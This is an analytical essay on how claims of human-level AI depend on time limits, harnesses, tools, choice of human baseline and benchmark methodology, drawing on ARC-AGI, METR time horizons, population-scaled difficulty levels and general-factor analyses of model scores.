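Time limits raise the same difficulty as cost. In 1997 chess programs on home computers had ratings of roughly 2400 to 2500, well below the world champion's, and Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him. Nobody at the time called home computers superhuman but slow, although they could have played much better with more time per move. To match an opponent 400 points stronger, a home computer would have needed about 100 to 10,000 times as long, if each doubling of time added 30 to 60 points (Grace's estimate for doubling the hardware). A game with two hours of thinking would then have taken between eight days and over two years.

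Any claim about human-level chess has to include a time limit. A program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly given unlimited time and memory, so if time didn't count, superhuman chess would have existed since someone first wrote down that method.

It also has to include the opponent's time limit. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people reportedly stayed competitive with computers for longer than in fast games. They used the time to analyse a few promising lines deeply, while programs spent much of it on an exponentially growing number of bad ones. Although the machine benefited when it alone had extra time, the person may have benefited more when both sides had it.

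People often observe that once AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than humans. This is partly a selection effect, because people rarely say that AI can do a task until it can do it at a useful speed.

### One model, two scores

The harness can make as much difference as the time limit. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when a game gets too long. The table shows the scores and costs at three of the six reasoning-effort settings.

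| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter helped more than any amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize judged that Astra had passed human parity in how few actions it needed, but it based this on a Provider Adapter run.

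Mixing results from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement but well short of 100%.

OpenAI had already complained that the test's usual settings made its models forget. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness, and 38.3%, with only a sixth as many tokens, when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material. Measured in Steinhardt's human-years, Sol did six times as much work in the run where it scored lower, which shows that tokens are a poor measure of what a model achieves.

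OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but it is right that people don't lose their train of thought after every move. For a comparison with people, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning seems fairer than one that discards it. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because testing every model under the same simple conditions makes models from different companies easier to compare. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

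A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. The human players couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### A knowledge test with a search engine

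Tools can supply some of the knowledge that a test is meant to measure. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web and run code, a difference of almost 200 questions. To stop the model from finding the answers online, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also marked an answer wrong if a review of the transcript confirmed that the model had taken it from such a site.

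Tools can also change how far apart two models seem. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model, which scored 42.7% without tools, 14 points behind Mythos Preview, and 60.0% with them, less than 5 points behind. The two companies may have provided different tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a search engine can make up for much of what a model doesn't know.

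### Should the person get the same tools?

Whether a person should get the same calculator and search engine as the machine depends on what we want to learn from the comparison, though equal access seems fair.

| AI | Person | What the comparison can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | No tools | How their own abilities compare | Both take a closed-book exam |
| Tools | No tools | What the AI's tools add, against a fixed human baseline | Astra runs code and players have no scratch pad |
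| No tools | Tools | Whether a bare model can match an equipped worker | A model adds in its head and a clerk uses a calculator |
| Tools | Tools | Which of them an employer should choose for the job | Both research a legal question online |

Removing tools from both sides may not make the comparison neutral, because it is hard to say where a model ends and its tools begin. For example, a model's memory of its last move can depend on a setting in the harness, whereas a person's memory is part of the person. Giving both sides the same tools doesn't guarantee equal conditions either. A model can read a hundred search results in the time a person takes to read one, so a search engine may help it more. A comparison meant to help an employer choose between them should include that advantage, because the employer would benefit from it.

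Testing an AI with tools against people without them is also useful, as long as the claim includes that condition. "Astra with a code interpreter beats people without one" is a good finding, but it becomes misleading when shortened to "Astra beats people".

The survey definition of HLMI requires unaided machines but doesn't specify what tools the human workers have. In 2026, many workers' tools include AI. If a person may use the AI being tested, they can always copy its answers and do as well as it does. The AI alone can then never beat a person who uses it sensibly. At best it can tie, once human advice no longer improves its results, a stage Yudkowsky calls "efficient".

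### What happens when people and AI work together

People who work with AI often do worse than if they had copied it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

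The outcome depended on which side was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
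| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If people and AI made errors independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People working with the AI came close to that limit on the birds, but on the reviews they rejected correct answers from the AI.

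Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, studied experiments with generative AI, such as language models, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples of it. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

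The experiments may also have been unfair to the humans. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 trials and no practice, and didn't tell people whether their answers were right. In the few studies that gave this feedback, teams tended to do slightly better than their stronger member (*g* = 0.12), while in the others they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17). But neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had tested feedback by giving it to only some participants.

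A person and an AI working together can clearly outperform either one alone when each has something the other lacks. In the programming test in *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, experienced programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The researchers kept only types of problem that leading models almost never solved, and added tedious work that made AI help valuable. The results therefore show that there are problems on which such teams do better, but not how common those problems are.

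### When human help stops adding anything

A person who reviews an AI's answers can fix wrong ones and spoil right ones. Let *p* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the person fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The review improves the result only if

(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *s*.

Suppose a careful reviewer fixes half of an AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she raises the score to 93.2%. If it is right 97% of the time, she lowers the score slightly, to 96.6%. She stops raising the score once the AI is right about 96% of the time, even though she is no worse at reviewing, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

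A simple average of two forecasts beats the better one if neither forecaster leans too high or too low, their errors are unrelated, and the weaker forecaster's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the stronger's. If the two tend to make the same errors, the weaker one has to be nearly as good as the stronger to help. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have often found gains from combining human and AI judgements statistically. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting the results of business ventures where this didn't help. Combining the forecasts of the best person and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no improvement over Gemini alone. The forecasters didn't talk to each other or the models, so discussion might still have helped.

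Chess players have worked with stronger machines for longer than anyone else. In "centaur" tournaments, people choose moves with the help of chess programs. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that programs have partly replaced and partly complemented people, and that how people add value can change as programs improve. Someone who can no longer suggest a better move might still help by choosing which positions the program should analyze longest. That contribution can disappear too, so evidence that human-computer teams once beat computers alone doesn't show that they still do.

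People will often still contribute something besides skill. Even the best architect has to ask clients how many bedrooms they want, and so does an AI that designs houses better than any architect. The clients' answer improves the design, but it isn't evidence that the AI is below human level at architecture.

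## Which people set the human level?

Even when an AI system and people have the same tools and time, the result depends on which people the system is compared with. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, which makes Astra look far below human level. But OpenAI estimates that the average person who took the test scored 48%, which makes Astra look above human level. Both human figures come from ARC Prize's own tests of the public.

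### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

Each game has several levels. For each level that a player completes, the score compares the number of actions they took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level gets 25% for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the total score for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and never completes the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%.

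A player could therefore score 62.7% either by completing every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in about five out of every eight games and completing no levels in the rest.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The 100% figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test. The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game once, without instructions. The foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two people completed every level, and it sent the other games back to their developers for changes.

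So the 100% describes a rule for choosing games and isn't anyone's score. Each person got through only about nine games in a 90-minute session, and different pairs of people may have completed different games.

The rule is also fairly lenient. Suppose only one person in five can complete a certain game. If ten people chosen at random try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%.

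The game would probably pass, although most people can't complete it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports completion rates that vary widely across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Altogether, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI at the test's launch "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize states its rule openly and has published every attempt at the public games. But momom2 is right that the rule doesn't show how well an average person does, and someone who reads only the headline could easily think that ordinary people score 100%.

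### Where the 48% comes from

The other figure, 48%, first appeared in OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which estimated the average tester's score from ARC Prize's records of people's games. The estimate is plausible. People completed 42% of the public games, and they also earn points for levels in games they don't finish but lose points when they use more actions than the baseline.

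OpenAI printed the estimate beside its models' scores on the public games, but Astra's 62.7% is for a separate set of 55 private games, which ARC Prize made significantly harder for both people and AI. If the 48% is an average for the public games, the same people would presumably score less on the private ones, so Astra's lead over the average tester is probably more than 15 points.

The average tester also differs somewhat from the average person. Everyone in the sample could get to a testing centre in San Francisco and was willing to spend 90 minutes there for pay. ARC Prize left out people who rushed through the games without much effort, which probably raised the average score.

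But many of the remaining testers may have given up early. They had 20 minutes for each game before someone prompted them to stop, but half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. They earned a bonus for each game they completed, so leaving a hard game for an easier one made sense. The 48% therefore partly reflects how long people were willing to keep trying, and a larger bonus might have raised it.

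### A baseline that gets harder to match

The human baseline *h* used to be the number of actions the second-best player took on a level. ARC Prize found that one lucky choice could give a player an unusually low count, so it switched to the median player. This raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize takes the median for each level from only the players who completed it, so the "median player" is not necessarily an average person. With an even number of players, it uses the slower of the middle two. If ten people complete an easy first level, the baseline comes from the sixth best of the ten. If only two of the ten complete the last level, it comes from the second best. An AI that exactly matches the baseline throughout such a game therefore plays like a typical tester at the start and like one of the best at the end.

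With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline, which is the testers' median, on 96% of levels. On average it needed 51.7% fewer, according to ARC Prize. This is good evidence that Astra, in that harness, learns these games in fewer steps than most of the testers, but it doesn't show that Astra beat the best player on each level.

momom2 also complains that the test can't measure superhuman performance. This is true of the score, which stops at 100%, but not of the number of actions. A player who needs half as many actions as the baseline and one who needs a tenth as many would both score 100%, and their action counts would still show who was better.

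### One set of puzzles, several human levels

ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, has had several human baselines. They range from 64% to 99%.

| People | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two early testers | Private set | 97% and 98% |
| Participants in an early study | 40 puzzles | 83.8% on average |
| 1,729 crowd workers | 400 training puzzles | 76% on average |
| The same crowd workers | 400 public evaluation puzzles | 64% on average |
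| The best of about ten crowd workers on each puzzle | 400 public evaluation puzzles | 99% |

The first row comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next test in the series. The paper attributes scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution". *H-ARC* (2024) was meant to replace the estimate based on 40 puzzles with one covering all 800. The crowd workers' results appear in a forum essay, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

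The last two rows describe the same people and puzzles. The human level rises from 64% to 99% only because the second figure counts a puzzle as solved if any worker solved it. If each worker had an independent 64% chance on every puzzle, almost every puzzle would have at least one solver among ten workers. The actual figure is a little lower because a few puzzles are hard for nearly everyone.

On ARC-AGI-1, it no longer matters much which of these baselines we choose. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98.5%, higher than any average in the table and about level with the best individual. The choice still matters on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives 60% for "typical humans off the street", while ARC Prize lists 100% for people. Astra's 95.0% is far above the first figure but below the second.

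That 100% again means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. Some puzzles have several parts, and a person who solved one part within two attempts counted as having solved the puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of a person scoring 100% on the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. People find ARC-AGI-2 harder than the first test. A chart that shows 98% for people on the first test and 100% on the second would suggest that the second is slightly easier, because the 98% was one person's score and the 100% combines different people's results.

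### Most benchmarks have weaker baselines or none

Most developers of AI benchmarks test far fewer people than ARC Prize did, and many test none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a comparison with people in 146 cases and no comparison in 305.

The comparisons that do exist are often poor. *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed them. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the review found that researchers often used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and didn't report how uncertain the human score was.

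The number of people tested and the tasks they are given can each change whether an AI system is judged to have reached human level. For example, AI Impacts' ImageNet baseline for untrained people came from only five people. Astra's 62.7% and the average tester's 48% seem to come from two different sets of games.

The human average can also be very uncertain when few people take the test. Suppose people's scores typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points. The average of ten people has a margin of error of about 16 points, so if they average 48%, a larger group might well average 60%. In that case, an AI that scored 55% would look better than people when it was actually worse. With 400 people, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points.

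Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities. It recommends that developers state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe what resources people could use and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

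### Everyone alive as the reference group

Stating who took a test doesn't make different tests comparable. If an AI beats crowd workers at puzzles and graduate students at chemistry, we can't tell which lead is larger. Romero and colleagues propose comparing every result with the same group, the world's population.

Let *p* be the share of people alive today who would answer a question correctly under exam conditions. Romero and colleagues define the question's level as

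*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where the base *B* is the factor by which the number of people who succeed shrinks with each extra level. With base 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2.

Suppose 2% of people, or one in 50, would answer a question correctly. With base 10, the question is at level 1.7, because 10 to the power of 1.7 is about 50. With base 5.1 it is at level 2.4, and with base 32 it is at level 1.1. The question is equally hard for people each time, but the steps between levels differ in size.

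The levels are useful alongside the 2% because nobody has given most AI benchmarks to a representative group of people. Romero and colleagues start from written descriptions of how demanding a question can be, from 0 to 5 or more, for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model rates each question against these descriptions. If we know the base for an ability, we can then estimate, without testing anyone, how many people would succeed. At level 3, about one person in 130 would succeed if the base is 5.1, and about one in 33,000 if it is 32.

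### Five sources, none of them the world

To find the bases, Romero and colleagues needed questions that people had already answered. They took these questions from five sources, using only ones that don't depend on pictures.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 on reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 on mathematics and science |
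| ICAR | Nearly 97,000 people with a mean age of 26, about 75% of them in the United States, plus later samples | 25 letter, number and verbal puzzles |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, from a study of people aged 40–69 | 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain aged 19–78 | 401 on subjects including arithmetic, anagrams, geography and science |

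None of these groups resembles the world population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to adjust the results. One PISA question gives a formula that connects the length of a man's steps with the number he takes per minute, and asks how fast he walks. 19% of the students answered correctly. The model is given the question, the 19% and a description of the students, and estimates what share of all people would succeed. The estimate has to account for the many adults who have forgotten their school mathematics, people who had little schooling, and small children.

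The researchers then compare these estimates with the written levels. For each ability, they keep only the questions that demand at least as much of it as of any other. They average the estimated difficulty at each level, on a scale where one unit means ten times fewer people, and draw a straight line through the averages. If the line rises by *m* units per level, the base is 10 to the power of *m*. The last column below shows the results of applying these bases to the question that 2% of people would answer.

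| Ability | Base | How well the line fits (*R*², at most 1) | Level of a question that 2% would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Metacognition (such as knowing what one doesn't know) | 6.7 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
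| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 7.1 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 0.43 | 8.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 | 16.9 |

The bottom three rows make little sense on a scale whose written descriptions stop at level 5. For spatial reasoning, questions that the language model rated as more demanding were estimated to be hardly any harder for people. The base is therefore close to 1, and the formula takes a huge number of tiny steps to reach 2%. Romero and colleagues conclude that the descriptions for such abilities need changing and that the top levels need harder questions.

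Some of the lines are also weakly supported. Each is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality explains almost none of the differences between them. The line for understanding other people's minds slopes the wrong way, so questions with a higher rating come out as easier. Romero and colleagues think this is because they had few questions at the higher levels. The table supports the claim that one base won't suit every ability, but not the exact values.

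### Can a language model estimate how the world would score?

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these questions, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave a language model the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the results of everyone who took the test.

On ICAR, five models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. But the ICAR problem is easy, because the subgroup is part of the group whose score the model has to estimate. In the main sample, 66% of the people were women. If 60% of the women and 50% of the men answered a question correctly, the overall figure would be 56.6%, so someone who repeated the women's score would be off by less than 4 points. Across the ICAR subgroups, repeating the subgroup's score gave an average error of 6.8 points, so the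 models' estimates were more accurate than that.

On TIMSS, the models didn't clearly do better than repeating the subgroup's score. Their estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the subgroup's score. They were also worse at showing which questions were hard, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true results, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores. For a test like TIMSS, it may be better to leave the scores alone than to have a language model adjust them.

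The models' success also depended on the country. For one group of countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. For another, including Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost unrelated to which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the text that models learn from. This difference is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would score, because most people don't live in countries like those in the first group.

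The models also give different estimates for the world population. On the TIMSS questions, these estimates differed from the pupils' actual scores by an average of 9 percentage points for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 43 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat. The two models' estimates must therefore be at least 34 points apart on average, and no data exist to show which is closer to the truth.

The logarithm reduces the effect of some of these errors. If a model estimates that 4% of people would answer a question when only 2% would, the level is wrong by 0.3 with base 10 and by 0.2 with base 32, but by 3 with the base for spatial reasoning.

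Even a perfect estimate would leave open which group to measure. The world population includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues point out that its level may be easier for AI to reach than that of educated, healthy adults. They reply that the population only fixes the units of the scale, much as the first metre was a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Anyone can then place nurses, 15-year-olds or an AI on the scale and compare them. This is a good answer when people compare an AI with a stated group, but it doesn't help when someone announces that an AI has passed "the human level" and means the middle of the world population.

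### Working time as a unit

METR's time horizon also measures AI in human terms, but it uses how long a task takes people instead of how many people can do it. METR has a model attempt tasks of many different lengths. If a task takes skilled people time *t*, the model's chance of success roughly follows the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with the task in place of the opponent.

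An 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, or *h* divided by 4 to the power of 1/*b*. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If *b* is 1, its 80% horizon is two hours. If *b* is 0.5, so that success falls more gradually, it is only 30 minutes. The 99% horizon is less than five minutes even on the steeper curve.

A model with a horizon of eight hours fails half of the tasks that take skilled people eight hours, so the horizon alone doesn't show that the model is as good as they are. We also need to know what share of skilled people complete those tasks, and we can't get this from the human times if they come only from people who finished.

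### Too few long tasks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Paying five engineers $100 an hour to spend 40 hours each on one task costs $20,000. If only half of those who try can finish, getting five completed attempts costs $40,000. Anyone who can't afford this has to estimate the times, as METR did for many of the benchmarks in its 2025 comparison of domains.

The shortage matters most for the best models. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any of them, and estimating it requires extending the curve. Suppose the longest tasks take people ten hours, there are 20 of them, and *b* is 1. Judging by these tasks alone, a model that completes 17 would have a 50% horizon of about 57 hours, while a model that completes 19 would have a horizon of 190 hours, more than three times as long.

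When a few results have a large effect, so do decisions about how to count them. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its current set of software tasks and warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated the data. No single number from that test is a reliable value for Sol's horizon. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

### Whose hours?

Romero and colleagues think a scale based on working time allows more meaningful comparisons than an average benchmark score does. But they note that the people whose times METR uses are a very specific group, and biased, as any sample is.

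Specifying a "skilled" person doesn't settle who should do the task. Suppose the engineer who wrote a large program needs one hour to fix a bug in it. An equally good engineer who has never seen the program needs eight hours, because she first has to learn how it works. If a model fixes 50% of such bugs, its horizon is one hour when measured by the first engineer's time and eight hours when measured by the second's.

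Romero and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that horizons double about every seven months. A factor of eight is three doublings, so at that rate the choice of engineer changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by 21 months. If horizons doubled every four months, the difference would be 12 months.

The choice of people may affect the growth rate less than the dates at which models reach a given horizon. If newcomers take eight times as long as the author on every task, every model's horizon is eight times as long, and the doubling time stays the same. But a newcomer's disadvantage may depend on the length of the task. If each doubling of the author's time multiplies the newcomer's by 2.3, a doubling time of seven months based on the author's times becomes about 5.8 months based on the newcomer's.

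Working time also doesn't measure how many people could do a task. Copying addresses into a spreadsheet and working out a step in a mathematical proof can each take an hour, but almost any office worker can do the first and very few people can do the second. Romero and colleagues' scales would separate the two tasks, because working time determines only one of the 18 dimensions, volume.

An employer only needs to compare the model with the person who would otherwise do the work. If that person is the engineer who wrote the program, the relevant time is the one hour she would take. If she has left the company and the alternative is a contractor, the relevant time is eight hours, and a model too unreliable to replace the engineer might still be worth using.

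## Do skills rise together closely enough for one scale?

An IQ score places people on one scale even though they have many different abilities. This works passably because those abilities tend to be correlated. People with better verbal skills, for example, usually have better memories and solve spatial puzzles better. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained it. If AI systems' skills were correlated in the same way, one number could summarise a system's abilities, and "human level" might be a point on that scale.

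*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.5, we would expect someone far above average on one test to be half as far above average on another.

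### What a factor analysis does

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether a few hidden scores, called factors, could account for the correlations between all pairs of tests. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If two tests each have a loading of 0.7 on the same factor and nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in people's scores on that test that the factor explains. With a loading of 0.7, the factor explains about half, which fits the 40% to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for the general factor in people. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance, so a person's IQ is only a rough guide to how well she reads a map.

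Finding a general factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that overlap between tests can also produce a general factor, an idea that goes back to Thomson in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, even though none of the abilities is general.

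A general factor found among people also need not appear among machines, because it describes differences within the group that took the tests. People share a brain design, and most of them go to school. If the test-takers were calculators, chess programs and translation programs, each would excel at one test and fail the others, so there would be no general factor.

A developer who spends more on computing power and data usually improves most of a language model's skills at once. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers work to raise their models' scores on benchmarks they know.

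### How closely language models' scores go together

The first studies reached different results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, plus a smaller one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis cannot reveal an ability that none of the tests measures. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

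Newer studies mostly find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one across ten popular benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and concluded that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. The first is the model's overall strength. The second measures whether it is relatively stronger at programming and long documents or at web research and competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes one large factor and a much smaller second one.

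| Source | Who took the tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | People, on mental tests | 40–50% |
| Epoch AI | Models, on benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 models, 7 benchmarks | 78% |
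| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 models, 4 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Krakauer and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) give 66% for Ilić and Gignac's study, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85%.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Krakauer, Epoch AI, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos used principal component analysis, a related method that gives higher figures when there are few tests. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the largest component explains

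(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

of the variance. With people's correlation of 0.5, that would be 60% for five tests. Krakauer's 90% for five tests corresponds to a correlation of almost 0.9, so the models' scores in his sample went together much more closely than people's do.

Much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from his data, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still large, but it is based on only 19 models.

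A large general factor also leaves room for differences on each test. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed how more than 4,000 models, many of them variants of a few originals, answered individual questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a statistical description with a single general factor assigned the first a higher chance of success 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models get larger, progress on one benchmark can come with worse results on another.

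Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the overlap to predict a model's other published scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. They still recommend running a benchmark when the aim is to find out where a model fails.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a score. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The expected score on a benchmark is

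1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))).

The Elo formula for chess uses the same kind of curve. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Because easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI set the units of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It likens the index to an IQ test, but says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A highly specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its field. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same improvement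 as going from 115 to 130.

The index serves its purpose of ranking language models and showing roughly how fast they improve, but putting people on the same scale is much harder.

### Rising together without being level

Suppose four models and a group of people take two tests.

| Test taker | Physics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% |
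| Model D | 100% | 50% |
| People | 35% | 90% |

The models' scores have a correlation of 1, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every model is better than people at physics and worse at reading clocks. A factor analysis of the models can't show this because it first subtracts their average score on each test. If all four models scored 40 points higher on clocks, the correlation would still be 1.

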